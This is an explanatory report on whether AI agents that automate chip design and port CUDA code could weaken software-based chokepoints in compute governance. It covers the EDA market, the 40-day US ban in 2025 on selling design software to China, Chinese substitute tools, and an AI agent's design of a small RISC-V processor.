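# Whether AI-automated chip design and code porting would dissolve software and tooling chokepoints

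## How chips are designed and programmed, and who controls the tools

Advanced AI runs on specialised chips, which depend on two kinds of software. Engineers use electronic design automation (EDA) software to design, check and lay out a chip before a factory makes it. Three firms sell most of the world's EDA software. Developers then program the finished chip using a platform of compilers and ready-made code. The best-known platform is CUDA, which Nvidia owns.

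Control of chip design and programming tools matters to governments that want a say in who builds advanced AI. Compute governance means steering AI development by controlling or monitoring access to computing hardware and whatever that hardware depends on. It works best at a chokepoint, a stage of the supply chain with so few suppliers that denying access to them stops or slows everyone downstream. Software chokepoints are particularly vulnerable to AI, which has become good at writing software. In 2025 and 2026, AI agents (language models that work in a loop with tools, running code and reacting to the results) designed simple processors, improved design tools and moved code from Nvidia's chips to rival ones. Agents may therefore dissolve controls that depend on programs being hard to write, though better code does much less to weaken controls that depend on factories.

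### From specification to factory

The MI455X, an AI accelerator from AMD, has 320 billion transistors on 12 pieces of silicon, made with 2 and 3 nanometre processes. The nanometre figures are names for generations of manufacturing, with smaller numbers for newer generations, and no longer measure anything on the chip. *The EDA Primer* (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, 2026) describes how such a chip is developed, a process that takes years.

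Planners first set targets for speed, power, area and cost. Architects divide the chip into blocks and simulate different sizes and connections for each. Engineers then write the design as code at the register-transfer level (RTL), which describes what the circuits do on each clock cycle. In most large chips, only 20 to 30 per cent of the RTL is the company's own, and the rest is licensed blocks such as processor cores and memory controllers. Synopsys and Cadence, the two biggest electronic design automation (EDA) firms, also sell such blocks, so a customer cut off from either firm can lose parts of its design as well as its tools.

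Verification takes up to 70 per cent of the project's effort. Simulators run the RTL against millions of random but legal inputs and compare the outputs with a reference model. Formal tools prove that a given property holds for every possible input, though they become slow on wide arithmetic circuits. Emulators imitate the chip in special hardware and run fast enough for programmers to boot Linux on them months before the chip exists.

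The next step is logic synthesis, in which a program translates the RTL into a network of logic gates from the factory's catalogue while balancing timing, area and power. Placement and routing software then positions the gates and wires them together over many rounds. Sign-off, the last set of checks, tests whether every signal arrives on time, enough voltage reaches every transistor, and the layout matches the intended circuit and obeys the factory's rules. In the step called tape-out, the designer exports the layout as a GDSII file and sends it to the foundry, the company that manufactures chips designed by others.

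Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA dominate the market for commercial chip design software. *EDA Market Primer* (Kundojjala, Patel and Wong, 2026) puts their combined share above 85 per cent. The 2024 figures in TrendForce's *U.S. Reportedly Lifts Export Curbs on EDA Software to China* (2025) add up to 74 per cent (31, 30 and 13). The higher figure includes Ansys, a simulation company that Synopsys bought in July 2025, which probably explains part of the difference. *Open-source PDKs and EDA tooling recommendations* (Multanen, Karkee and colleagues, 2026), an EU-funded survey, lists at least one free tool for every stage of digital design, including OpenROAD, which goes from RTL to GDSII without human intervention.

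| Stage | Main commercial tools (market share where known) | Open alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Synopsys DSO.ai, chip firms' in-house tools | gem5, Renode |
| Writing RTL | Synopsys VC SpyGlass (error checking) | Verible, Chisel |
| Verification | Synopsys VCS (45–50%), Cadence Xcelium (40–45%), Siemens Questa; Cadence and Synopsys emulators | Verilator, Icarus Verilog, SBY; FireSim |
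| Logic synthesis | Synopsys Design Compiler (84–85%), Cadence Genus | Yosys |
| Placement and routing | Synopsys IC Compiler II and Fusion Compiler, Cadence Innovus | OpenROAD, LibreLane |
| Sign-off | Synopsys PrimeTime for timing (over 90%), Siemens Calibre for layout (over 85%) | KLayout, Magic, Netgen |

Every row of the table has an open tool, but together these tools do not provide an open route to an AI chip. Multanen and colleagues ran two processor designs through OpenROAD's flow and through commercial tools. For CVA6, a popular open core, the commercial result was 8.3 per cent smaller, which is a tolerable difference. For a custom signal-processing core, it was 31.7 per cent smaller. One reason is that Yosys, the synthesis tool in OpenROAD's flow, does not optimise a design's timing.

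Freitas, Guimarães and colleagues (2025), in *Using Open Source EDA Tools in ASICs for HEP*, found wider gaps. They ran both flows with the same RTL, constraints and 130 nm process. With the open tools, a small controller was 53 per cent larger and used 118 per cent more power, while a noise filter took up more than twice the area and used more than three times the power. The power figures come from simulation, and the circuits are tiny and run at 50 MHz, so the ratios can't be assumed to hold for an accelerator. The results suggest that the penalty varies widely between designs and can be large even for easy ones.

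Scale is a separate problem. CVA6 has about 249,000 gates, or roughly a million transistors at four per gate, and routing it took up to 55 gigabytes of memory in the European tests. The MI455X has about 300,000 times as many transistors. Engineers build big chips block by block, so this gap is not an absolute limit. But Multanen and colleagues report that even slight increases in complexity sharply raise runtime and memory use, and that a user who has to fix something during detailed routing must start the run again.

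OpenROAD reports more than 600 tape-outs, but these came through shared manufacturing programmes at 130 and 180 nm, and the most advanced process it lists is 12 nm. Linux Pro Magazine's *Changing the Chip Industry* describes open silicon as serving sensors, microcontrollers and home appliances and not competing at the leading edge.

### What the foundry holds

A better algorithm could close much of that gap in area, but it could not supply the process design kit (PDK), the foundry's data files describing what its manufacturing process can build. Without a PDK, nobody can make a real layout, whatever software they own. Synthesis needs the kit's catalogue of gates, timing analysis needs its measurements of how fast each gate switches, and layout checks need its rules, which number more than 25,000 at 3 nm.

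Foundries share these kits only under non-disclosure agreements. According to Wong and colleagues, the largest customers get access three or more years before production and help shape the process. Ordinary customers must accept the rules as written, and universities may get a limited subset many years later. Wong and colleagues count only one fully open production kit, SkyWater's for 130 nm. Multanen and colleagues also count kits from GlobalFoundries and the German institute IHP, and a partial 55 nm release by the Chinese foundry ICSprout in October 2025. None is close to the process generations used for AI accelerators. Researchers have an open 7 nm kit, ASAP7, but it describes a predicted process, and no factory will make chips from it.

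Sign-off also ties the design tools to the factory. Foundries develop each PDK with the EDA firms, starting about two years before production, and then specify which checking tools customers must use. TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry that makes most leading AI chips, wants layouts that pass Calibre, and Kundojjala and colleagues say the same of Samsung and Intel. ABI Research notes that TSMC expanded its partnerships with all three EDA firms in September 2025 to certify its latest design flows. Layout rules also come in tool-specific formats, so someone would have to rewrite them before a free checker could read them. An AI agent might well do that rewriting, but the foundry would still have to provide the rules and accept the result.

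### From PyTorch to the chip

Programming a finished chip involves no such gatekeeper. A developer typically writes a model as a series of operations on large tables of numbers, using PyTorch, an open-source framework that Meta released. When a line of code multiplies two matrices, PyTorch checks which kind of chip holds the data and calls a library for that chip. On Nvidia hardware, that library is cuBLAS. PyTorch uses cuDNN for many other neural-network operations and NCCL for moving data between chips. All three libraries are part of Nvidia's CUDA software.

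The library picks a kernel, a small program that runs one operation on the chip. A matrix kernel cuts the matrices into tiles, copies each tile from the chip's large, slow memory into its small, fast memory, multiplies, and writes the answer back. The best tile size and copying order depend on the chip, so a correct kernel can still waste most of the hardware. The share of a chip's peak speed that real software achieves, its utilisation, depends heavily on this tuning. Where no library kernel fits, developers write their own in CUDA's dialect of C++ or in Triton, an open language from OpenAI. A compiler turns the code into the chip's own instructions, and a driver loads them.

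Alternatives exist for every layer. PyTorch and Triton are already open source, as is most of ROCm, AMD's counterpart to CUDA. Google's chips use a compiler called XLA, and Huawei's Ascend chips use a platform called CANN. ROCm, XLA and CANN come with other companies' chips, so the practical question is usually whether someone can do without Nvidia's chips, rather than whether they can replace CUDA on them. Switching requires porting, which means changing software so that it runs correctly, and ideally fast, on a different chip.

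Agents are better suited to this work than to sign-off because code can be run on the chip to check whether it works and how fast it is. The Next Web's *Nvidia’s real moat was never the chips. AI has started rewriting it* reports a claim by Jeremy Nixon, founder of the startup Infinity, that agents rebuilt CUDA-like software for the chip firm D-Matrix in about 10 hours. Others are more skeptical. Bing Xu, who sold a chip-software startup to Nvidia, calls verification "the biggest bottleneck". Chris Lattner, whose company Modular sells software that runs across different chips, thinks the hype is "very overblown" because writing code is a small part of making it fit for production. Nixon and Lattner both have products to sell, and neither view is conclusive without measurements.

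### Which properties of compute depend on software

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard account of why governments would use computing hardware to govern AI. AI also needs data, algorithms and skilled people, but compute has four properties that make it easier to govern.

- It is detectable: large-scale training takes thousands of chips in buildings that draw megawatts of power.
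- It is excludable: whoever holds a chip can keep others off it, and two users cannot have the same processing time at once.
- It is quantifiable: an inspector can count chips and look up their operations per second, memory and bandwidth.
- Its supply is concentrated: a few firms dominate chip design and fabrication, and one, the Dutch company ASML, makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits.

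Detectability depends little on software. Porting a model from one chip to another does not hide a data centre, although Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that training could be harder to detect if it were spread across many sites. Better software would make it easier to spread training this way. The chips themselves are excludable because they are physical objects.

Programming tools affect how accurately an inspector can measure a cluster's computing power. Adding up the rated speeds of its chips gives only the maximum it can do. Two clusters with the same rating can deliver very different amounts of work if one runs badly tuned kernels.

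Concentration is the property that AI-automated chip design and code porting could weaken most. Sastry and colleagues see it as strengthening the other three properties, since a regulator can track goods more easily when few companies handle them. Some of the concentration is physical, in ASML's machines and TSMC's factories. Some depends on code, including part of the EDA firms' position and, to the extent that customers stay for CUDA, part of Nvidia's hold on AI chip design. If AI agents wrote good substitutes for EDA software and CUDA, chip design would become less concentrated, but manufacturing would remain as concentrated as before.

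Sastry and colleagues rate algorithms low on detectability and excludability because anyone can easily copy information, and they recall the US government's failed attempt in the 1970s to restrict the RSA encryption method. Design tools are also information, so they aren't naturally scarce. This is awkward for anyone who wants to govern through them, because something else has to keep them scarce.

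### Legal chokepoints and commercial lock-in

Control over EDA software rests on the licence. Customers once bought the software outright and could skip updates when money was short. Under the time-based contracts that replaced those sales, Kundojjala and colleagues write, a customer who stops paying loses access entirely. Customers also rely on the vendor for support, updates and access to each new foundry process. A state with jurisdiction over the three vendors can therefore grant or refuse access, which makes EDA a legal chokepoint. TrendForce reports that in late May 2025 the US government ordered the vendors to stop selling to China without an export licence, then relented in early July.

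Nvidia, by contrast, gives its CUDA software away and earns its money on the chips, and no state uses access to CUDA as a control. Customers stay because it is hard to leave. The Next Web points to the millions of lines of company code and the working habits built on CUDA, and to internal Amazon documents that once called it a major roadblock to the adoption of Amazon's own AI chips. Economists would call this lock-in, and it benefits Nvidia regardless of government policy.

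Software lock-in can still strengthen a control on hardware. Suppose a government bars a company from buying Nvidia's chips, and the company turns to a domestic chip. If its models run poorly there because all the good software is written for CUDA, the ban hurts the company more than the difference in hardware alone would. Agents that port the code well would remove that added harm. If the same agents ported the same code to AMD's or Google's chips for an American customer, Nvidia would lose some business, but no export control would be weakened, since the United States can restrict those chips too.

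EDA also has strong commercial lock-in. A firm that changes its synthesis tool has to rerun placement, routing and every later check, and at least 95 per cent of customers renew each year. But lock-in only holds customers who are free to stay, and restricted firms have to switch regardless. Chinese firms that lose access to Synopsys will accept a painful switch that Nvidia or Apple would never consider. A substitute can therefore weaken a ban even if it fails in the open market.

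### Four tests

The effect of a tool on a country's or a company's computing power comes down to simple arithmetic:

usable compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation

Foundries determine how many chips can be made and limit how fast they run. Design tools also affect both, since fewer chips fit on a wafer when each layout is larger. If a whole chip were 53 per cent larger, the penalty Freitas and colleagues measured on one small block, a wafer would yield about a third fewer chips. Programming tools affect how fully the chips are used. Whether AI loosens a given control depends on four questions.

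An AI agent puts pressure on the chokepoint only if it replaces the commercial design tool or improves a free one enough to take its place. An agent that operates Synopsys's software faster than an engineer could gives Synopsys more business. Kundojjala and colleagues estimate that AI features multiply a project's use of metered tool licences by three to five.

**Is the substitute good enough for a leading AI chip?** A design tool must handle a current manufacturing process and billions of transistors, and produce chips with area and power close to what commercial software achieves. Kernels must give correct answers at a speed near that of the chip maker's own libraries. A tool that produces a working microcontroller at 130 nm passes the first test but not this one.

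**Can the restricted party get it?** Anyone can download open-source code. Synopsys can withhold a model it keeps on its own servers as easily as the software that model runs, and an agent that depends on an American laboratory's model is just as easy to withhold. This test also applies to PDKs, because even an excellent layout program is of little use to a company if its foundry won't share its design rules.

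Replacing a tool gives a chip designer or user more compute only if lack of the tool was the limit. A Chinese designer with perfect EDA software but no foundry willing or able to make its chip could produce a GDSII layout file but no chips, so replacing the software would add no compute. On the programming side, better kernels can get more work out of existing chips. A company whose chips run at 40 per cent of their peak could get at most two and a half times as much work from them this way, and after that it would need more chips.

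## The 2025 US ban on chip design software for China

For about six weeks in 2025, the three main vendors of chip design software (EDA) needed a US government licence to supply their ordinary products to anyone in China. Earlier US controls had covered only software for designing one type of transistor, or sales to particular companies. The Trump administration dropped the new restriction as part of a trade deal. The episode is rare evidence of how much power a government gets from using EDA as a legal chokepoint, and of how the restricted side reacts.

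### The controls before 2025

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, restricted the most advanced chip design tools in *Implementation of Certain 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions on Four Section 1758 Technologies* (2022). The controls on electronic design automation (EDA) software took effect on 14 October 2022 and cover software for designing chips with gate-all-around transistors. In these transistors, the gate that switches the current on and off completely surrounds the channel the current flows through, which gives better control over leakage. BIS described this structure as key to making chips at 3 nanometres and below. Governments in the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate their export controls, had agreed on the restriction in December 2021.

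A tool needs a licence under this control, class 3D006, if its maker "specially designed" it to take a gate-all-around design from RTL to GDSII, or to optimise the design's power or timing. That test is hard to apply because a routing program, for example, can work with many kinds of transistor and takes the details of each from the foundry's PDK. BIS conceded that the requirement "can be difficult to ascertain" and asked the industry which features particularly suited gate-all-around circuits.

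The 2022 control left Chinese companies free to buy tools for older types of transistor. It probably had little effect on chips made in China, where foundries trailed TSMC in advanced manufacturing. Chinese designers would mostly have needed gate-all-around tools for chips that foreign foundries would make.

In December 2024, BIS restricted exports to Chinese EDA companies. *Additions and Modifications to the Entity List* (2024) added 140 organisations to BIS's list of restricted recipients. They included Empyrean, a major Chinese EDA firm listed under its Chinese name, Beijing Huada Jiutian, along with six affiliates in other Chinese cities and one in South Korea. Exporters now need a licence to send these companies anything covered by US export rules, and BIS refuses applications by default. BIS said it listed the companies because they help to develop or produce chips for military use.

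The listing may make Empyrean's tools harder to develop, but it doesn't stop Chinese designers from using them, and it didn't affect what they could buy from Synopsys or Cadence. BIS published other rules the same day that clarified how the controls apply to software keys, as the law firm Morgan Lewis noted in *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024). Keys are the codes that unlock licensed programs, so they matter in an industry that rents out its software.

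### Three letters

BIS wrote to Cadence and Siemens on 23 May 2025, and Synopsys received its letter on 29 May. Cadence described its letter in a regulatory filing, which TipRanks reproduced in *Cadence Design says engaging with BIS for clarification on EDA export license*. The company now needed a licence to export, re-export or transfer EDA software (class 3D991) and technology, meaning technical know-how (class 3E991), if any party to the transaction was in China. It also needed one for Chinese military users anywhere else. Both classes are broad and cover ordinary commercial products, not only those for the newest transistors.

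Lawyers call this kind of document an "is informed" letter. BIS uses it to impose an extra licence requirement on the recipient alone, without publishing a rule. In *BIS Takes Aim at Chinese Semiconductor Industry With Novel Export Controls Approach*, the law firm Kirkland & Ellis considered the 2025 letters a new use of the tool because BIS named China itself as the unacceptable risk. Cadence had received a more typical letter in November 2021. According to a Department of Justice court document, that letter concerned a single customer, which BIS suspected of acting as a front for a Chinese military university.

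The three letters sent to Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens covered most of the Chinese market for chip design software. *US lifts China export curbs on Synopsys, Siemens, Cadence software* (MLex, 2025) puts their combined share of that market above 70 per cent. A Morgan Stanley estimate, cited in a news story reposted on SemiWiki, is higher, at 82 per cent of revenue in 2024. TrendForce puts their share of the world market at 74 per cent, so China was roughly as dependent on them as the rest of the world, and possibly more so.

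Siemens is a German company, but it also stopped selling and supporting the affected tools in China, so a Chinese customer who lost Synopsys couldn't switch to the big European supplier. This is unusual for a product the United States restricts, and it makes EDA a stronger legal chokepoint than products that allied companies are free to supply instead.

### What Chinese designers could still use

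According to Kirkland & Ellis, Chinese customers could keep running software already installed on their own computers, but the letters prohibited updates, patches and other services. Trivium China reported in *Synopsys halts China sales amid uncertainty over EDA export controls* (2025) that Synopsys stopped selling in China while the scope of the restrictions was still unclear.

A Chinese team halfway through a chip could therefore carry on, as long as it didn't need a bug fix, a newly licensed processor block or support for a new factory process. The ban would have hurt more as time-based contracts expired, since vendors would presumably have needed an export licence to renew them. Few contracts are likely to have expired in the six weeks the ban lasted. Old versions of the software also become less useful as foundries move to new processes and certify new tools for them.

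Even so, the ban changed how customers behaved. Sassine Ghazi, the chief executive of Synopsys, told investors in September that the impact had lasted longer than the restriction. Customers were asking whether to make multi-year commitments and whether they could finish and tape out a chip once they had started it. A chip takes years to develop, so a designer has to consider whether another ban might come before the chip is finished.

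### What the ban cost the vendors

Cadence lost little revenue in China, according to its *Earnings Call Transcript* (2025). China provided 9 per cent of its revenue in the second quarter, down from 11 per cent in the first. Total second-quarter revenue was $1.275 billion, so an 11 per cent share would have added roughly $25 million. Cadence also had to leave some Chinese bookings out of its backlog, because the letters were still in force when the quarter ended. But stronger sales elsewhere more than made up for the gap. Revenue grew 20 per cent from a year earlier, and the company raised its forecast.

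Synopsys did worse. It suspended its financial guidance on the day the letter arrived, and in September it reported that revenue from design IP, the blocks it licenses to customers, had fallen 8 per cent to $428 million. A Morgan Stanley analyst on the call estimated the shortfall against expectations at about $120 million. Reuters reported the shares fell nearly 18.5 per cent after the market closed.

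Ghazi listed the disruption to Chinese design projects first among the causes of Synopsys's shortfall, but he also blamed trouble at a large foundry customer and the company's own decisions about which products to develop. He didn't say how much each had contributed. Cadence received the same kind of letter, yet its IP business grew by more than 25 per cent in the second quarter. It therefore seems unlikely that the ban alone caused most of Synopsys's shortfall, although the two companies may depend on China to different degrees and their quarters end a month apart. Siemens confirmed that the restrictions had been imposed and then lifted, but gave no figure for lost sales.

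### Why Washington withdrew the letters

BIS withdrew the restrictions on 2 July 2025, 40 days after the first letters. Synopsys announced the change that day. Siemens had restored full access by 3 July, according to its software chief in *A statement from Tony Hemmelgarn* (2025).

The withdrawal was part of a trade agreement. TrendForce, citing Bloomberg, reported that the United States agreed to allow shipments of chip design tools, ethane and jet engines if China sped up approvals for critical mineral exports. The two governments had held talks in London in early June, and China's commerce ministry described the framework on 27 June, according to Caixin Global's *U.S. Lifts Export Ban on Chip Design Software to China* (2025).

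One explanation is that restricting EDA gave Washington strong leverage, which it traded for valuable concessions. While the ban was in force, the law firm Kirkland & Ellis wrote that the ban fitted a wider effort to gain leverage over China in negotiations on rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, electronics and chipmaking, and that the administration might retract the letters if relations improved. BIS had told the vendors that shipments to China carried an unacceptable risk of military use. That risk is unlikely to have changed much in 40 days, so the quick withdrawal suggests that bargaining was a large part of the ban's purpose.

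The other explanation is that the ban hurt the United States too much to keep. The vendors' losses are weak evidence for this, because Cadence barely suffered and Synopsys disclosed the worst of its damage two months after the withdrawal, although both could have warned officials privately. China's hold over minerals is much stronger evidence. Ruberry (2026), in *New report shows US chip industry’s reliance on China*, reports that China has about 90 per cent of the rare earths needed to manufacture semiconductors. Without them, American factories would have trouble making many products, including chips.

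Synopsys had another reason to want better relations with Beijing. Ghazi told investors he had gone to China six times during the quarter to work on the purchase of Ansys. The deal closed on 17 July, 15 days after BIS withdrew the letters. The timing suggests that a vendor of American software can itself be exposed to Chinese pressure, though it doesn't prove that the two events were connected.

The bargaining explanation fits the record better, but that doesn't mean EDA gave the United States more leverage than minerals gave China. By keeping the ban, the United States mainly risked China withholding minerals, which were also what Washington wanted in exchange for lifting it. The agreement also covered ethane and jet engines, so nobody can say how much the design tools were worth on their own. The episode shows only that EDA was valuable enough to include in the bargain and that the United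 States wanted the minerals more than it wanted the ban.

For compute governance, this is a poor way to use a chokepoint. Forty days of restriction could do little to reduce the number of AI chips China would have, because most design work could continue, but it was long enough to warn every Chinese designer. A government trying to slow China's chip development would have needed to keep the restriction in place for years and find a way to cope with the loss of rare earths during that time.

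### The October threat and the rules in force

The dispute over minerals resumed in the autumn. On 10 October 2025, the day after China announced wider controls on rare earths, President Trump threatened on social media to impose export controls on "any and all critical software" from 1 November. He didn't define the phrase, but it could easily have included EDA. The threat lapsed after Trump met President Xi Jinping in South Korea at the end of the month and the two sides agreed to a truce.

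*BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), by the law firm Miller & Chevalier, lists no software rule arising from the threat. It says the US increasingly uses export controls as a tool of foreign policy, whereas earlier governments used them mainly for national security. In *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026), Rhodium Group also sees Washington choosing between transactions with China and robust enforcement, but thinks a middle path is more likely.

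| Measure | What it restricts | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Class 3D006, since October 2022 | Design software for gate-all-around transistors | No recorded repeal |
| Entity List | US exports, including EDA, to named organisations | In force |
| Empyrean's listing, since December 2024 | US exports to Empyrean and its named affiliates | No recorded removal |
| Letters on 3D991 and 3E991, May 2025 | New sales, updates and support for customers in China | Withdrawn on 2 July 2025 |
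| Threat of October 2025 | "Critical software" | No known rule |

The table is based on BIS's published rules, the vendors' accounts of BIS's letters, and Miller & Chevalier's review, which runs to the end of June 2026. The review records only one removal from the Entity List in 2025, and no additions or removals in the first half of 2026. There is less evidence for the second half of the year. A web report in September of a new EDA control is unconfirmed, and the rule BIS issued in November concerns foundries and data centres. Most likely, then, a Chinese company not on the Entity List could still buy mainstream American design tools in December 2026, but its supplier needed a licence to sell it the tools for gate-all-around chips.

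More companies may lose access to EDA software. In September 2025, BIS published a rule that extends the Entity List to any company in which listed organisations own at least 50 per cent. It suspended the rule during the trade talks, until 10 November 2026. According to Miller & Chevalier, the rule would then take effect automatically unless BIS delayed or revised it again. A chip designer whose majority owner is on the list would lose access to EDA even if the designer itself is not listed.

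BIS punishes vendors who break these rules, though sometimes many years later. In July 2025, Cadence admitted that employees of its Chinese subsidiary had knowingly supplied organisations that build supercomputers for China's military and nuclear weapons programmes. BIS fined Cadence $95 million, and the company agreed with the Department of Justice to forfeit another $45 million. A BIS charging document cites 56 sales or loans between 2015 and 2020 to an alias of the National University of Defense Technology. The alias gave its address as 54 Beiya Road in Changsha, and the university had a campus at 54 Deya Road.

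The university therefore got American design tools for about five years after BIS put it on the list, and no AI agent was involved. A blacklist fails whenever a vendor doesn't know, or prefers not to know, who the customer is, and a ban on the whole country is easier to enforce in this respect.

### How far Chinese tools have come

TrendForce reported in July 2025 that China's domestic EDA firms, which it names as Empyrean, Primarius and Semitronix, lagged behind, especially in gate-all-around tools. If the three Western vendors had 82 per cent of Chinese revenue in 2024, these firms together had at most 18 per cent.

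Empyrean has since moved into harder work. Cao reports in *China’s chip design software firms back Huawei’s new scaling law* that the company launched Argus in 2026, a program that checks the layout of chips made from stacked circuits. Huawei hopes stacking will let China match the transistor density and performance of leading chips without the lithography machines China can't buy, and aims to reach the equivalent of a 1.4 nanometre process by 2031. Researchers at Peking University have also presented a prototype design tool that they consider compatible with Huawei's approach. Analysts told Cao that Chinese vendors still faced serious difficulties.

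Empyrean would struggle to persuade TSMC to accept its Argus tool in place of Siemens's Calibre. A Chinese foundry that expects another American ban has more reason to certify Argus and to share its layout rules with Empyrean. So the part of the EDA chokepoint that depends on foundries could weaken inside China even if nothing changes in Taiwan, though the chips would still be limited to what Chinese factories can make. Empyrean also faces competition in tools for stacked chips. Cadence already sells such tools and has worked with TSMC on the design flow for several years.

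In September 2026, Empyrean announced that AI agents had made design work four times as fast. *Chiński gigant EDA stawia na agentową AI* (PurePC, 2026) reports that this figure refers to one design task, which the agents cut from four weeks to one. If that task came up once in a two-year project and held up everything else, saving three weeks would shorten the project by about 3 per cent. The saving would be larger if engineers had to repeat the task many times. Empyrean sells the platform, and its figure for one task is weak evidence of how its tools compare with those from Synopsys on a complete AI chip.

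### Substitution through denial and through AI

Many critics argue that export controls speed up the development of Chinese substitutes. This is plausible for EDA, because a ban pushes designers onto weaker domestic tools, which gives domestic vendors revenue and bug reports from demanding customers. Investors evidently believed this in May 2025, when shares of Chinese EDA companies rose on news of the letters, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese Chip Design Software Stocks Jump as Synopsys, Cadence Weigh Impact*.

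Customers' response was less encouraging for the Chinese vendors, because there was no rush to leave their US suppliers. Cadence had expected its sales in China to stay flat in 2025, but in late July, after the ban, it thought they would probably grow a little. Some customers may have been stocking up in case of another ban, and some may have bought Chinese tools as well.

Much of the evidence for faster substitution comes from outside EDA. *America's China Licensing Regime Now Helps Beijing* (Khalid, 2026) cites an August survey by the US-China Business Council, whose members want to sell to China. In it, 82 per cent of companies with delayed export licences said a Chinese or other non-American supplier was ready to take the order. That may be true of industrial equipment, but when all three leading EDA vendors received letters, no comparable foreign supplier was ready to replace them.

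*US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'* (Hale, 2026), a TechRadar news story of 3 September, relays a report and gives its conclusion in the headline. The headline refers to technology supply chains in general, so it doesn't establish that Chinese EDA improved because of the controls. *The impact of the US-China chip ban on third parties* (Klement, 2026) draws on a European Commission study that found China's share of the world semiconductor industry rose by 18 per cent between 2017 and 2023. That period ended before BIS listed Empyrean. The share also counts simple chips along with advanced ones, and its rise doesn't show how fast China would have grown without controls.

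*Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* (Wessner, 2026) takes the more moderate position that controls can delay China's progress but can't secure a lasting American lead. This is compatible with the idea that denying China software speeds its development of substitutes. A ban can slow Chinese designers for several years while it finances the companies that will eventually make it useless. Whether the ban is worthwhile depends on how important those years are.

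It is even harder to tell how much AI has contributed. The Chinese Academy of Sciences introduced an AI-driven chip design system called Qimeng in June 2025, during the ban. Chang and Li's *China rolls out AI chip design system 'Qimeng'* presents it as a way to reduce dependence on American tools. Such a system takes more than two or three weeks to build, so the May letters can't have caused it. The 2022 controls may well have encouraged the work, in which case denial and AI both contributed and their effects can't be cleanly separated.

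No published figures separate the two causes, but denial probably accounts for more of the substitution so far. Chinese EDA firms were already building their tools before agents could do much of the work, and Empyrean's only public evidence for AI is a speedup on one task. Its rivals also have agents, and Cadence told investors in July 2025 that its agent-based product delivered chips five to ten times faster, a bigger claim than Empyrean made 14 months later. Vendors' speed claims are hard to compare, but they show no sign that AI has narrowed the gap. If every vendor's tools improve at a similar rate, Chinese designers have no new reason to leave Cadence for Empyrean unless Washington cuts them off again.

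## An AI agent designs a RISC-V processor

In March 2026, the startup Verkor reported that its AI agent had designed a small processor in 12 hours, from a page of requirements to a finished layout. The agent used free layout software instead of tools from Synopsys or Cadence. The processor, VerCore, runs RISC-V, an instruction set (the commands a processor understands) that anyone may use without a licence. VerCore is limited evidence that an agent, free tools and a free instruction set can together get around most controls on chip design, because it is tiny, Verkor has not manufactured it, and governments had little control over simple RISC-V processors even before AI could design them.

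### From 219 words to a layout

Verkor's agent, Design Conductor, consists of many language-model sessions that edit files, run commands and start more sessions. They share a memory and a knowledge base of chip design techniques (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, *Design Conductor*, 2026). The company doesn't name the models and keeps the details of the system secret.

The user wrote only a 219-word requirements document. It described a 32-bit core that handles basic integer instructions and multiplication, starts instructions one at a time in order, and passes each through five stages, like an assembly line. The targets were a clock rate of 1.6 GHz, an average of at most 1.5 cycles per instruction, and the highest possible score on CoreMark, a common benchmark for small processors. It also specified OpenROAD for the layout, ASAP7 as the PDK, and Spike, a program that simulates a correct RISC-V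 processor, as the reference for testing.

Design Conductor first wrote a design proposal. A separate session reviewed the multiplier plan by stepping cycle by cycle through seven cases, such as a multiplication followed by an addition that needs its result. It raised two major concerns. The agent then wrote the RTL for each module and a testbench, which is code that feeds inputs to a circuit and checks the outputs. Each module had to pass its tests before the agent moved on.

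Next, the agent ran whole programs on the simulated processor and compared every register and memory operation with Spike's. At one point, VerCore's third write went to register 5, while Spike's went to register 2. The agent converted the simulator's recording of the signals into a table, wrote a Python script to find the first difference, and traced it to a jump in the program. By the time a jump takes effect, a pipelined processor has already fetched the next instruction and has to discard it, but VerCore was executing it. The agent fixed bugs this way until VerCore matched Spike on all the test programs, including CoreMark.

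The last stage was timing closure, which means changing a design until every signal arrives within one clock cycle. OpenROAD produced a layout and a report on the slowest paths, the agent rewrote the RTL to shorten them, and the process repeated. The agent developed a fast four-stage multiplier this way. It also took two branch-handling designs through to layout, then chose the one that wastes one cycle per taken branch instead of two.

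Verkor ended the run after a set number of tokens, the fragments of text that language models read and write. The best version reached 1.48 GHz, 7.5 per cent below the target, and scored 3,261 on CoreMark. Its layout measures 70 micrometres on each side, about the width of a human hair.

Krishna and colleagues compare the score to that of the Celeron SU2300, a low-power Intel laptop chip they date to 2011. The comparison is generous to VerCore because CoreMark is a small program that makes little use of main memory, and VerCore has connections for caches but no caches, whereas the Celeron was a complete product. The paper's title also calls VerCore "Linux-capable". According to Tom's Hardware's *AI agent designs a complete RISC-V CPU from a 219-word spec sheet*, Verkor says the processor can run a variant of uClinux, a version of Linux for simple processors, in simulation. In the post *An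 agent autonomously builds a 1.5 GHz Linux-capable RISC-V*, a compiler engineer judges the work comparable to a top term project by a team of undergraduates at an elite university.

### Mistakes and costs

The agent made some mistakes that an experienced designer would probably have avoided. Its first circuits for passing results between stages were often too slow, and it noticed the problem only in the timing reports. When one version missed its timing target, the agent began adding pipeline stages instead of looking for a simpler fix. It sometimes treated RTL as ordinary software, and once reasoned that fewer dependent lines of code would make the circuit faster. A circuit's speed depends on the gates and wires a signal must pass through, so shorter code can produce a slower chip. Krishna and colleagues say these errors wasted time and tokens but did not stop the processor from working,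 because the tools' reports exposed them.

The requirements also had to be very precise. Without the limit on cycles per instruction, the agent sometimes produced a significantly slower processor. So someone who knew what to ask for had made several important decisions before the 12 hours began. The researchers estimate that taking a chip to production would still require five to 10 human experts, according to Tom's Hardware.

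The cost of the run is unknown. Tom's Hardware writes that the design required "many tens of billions of tokens", but Krishna and colleagues use that phrase to describe how much work their system must be able to sustain. They do not report how many tokens it took to design VerCore or what those tokens cost.

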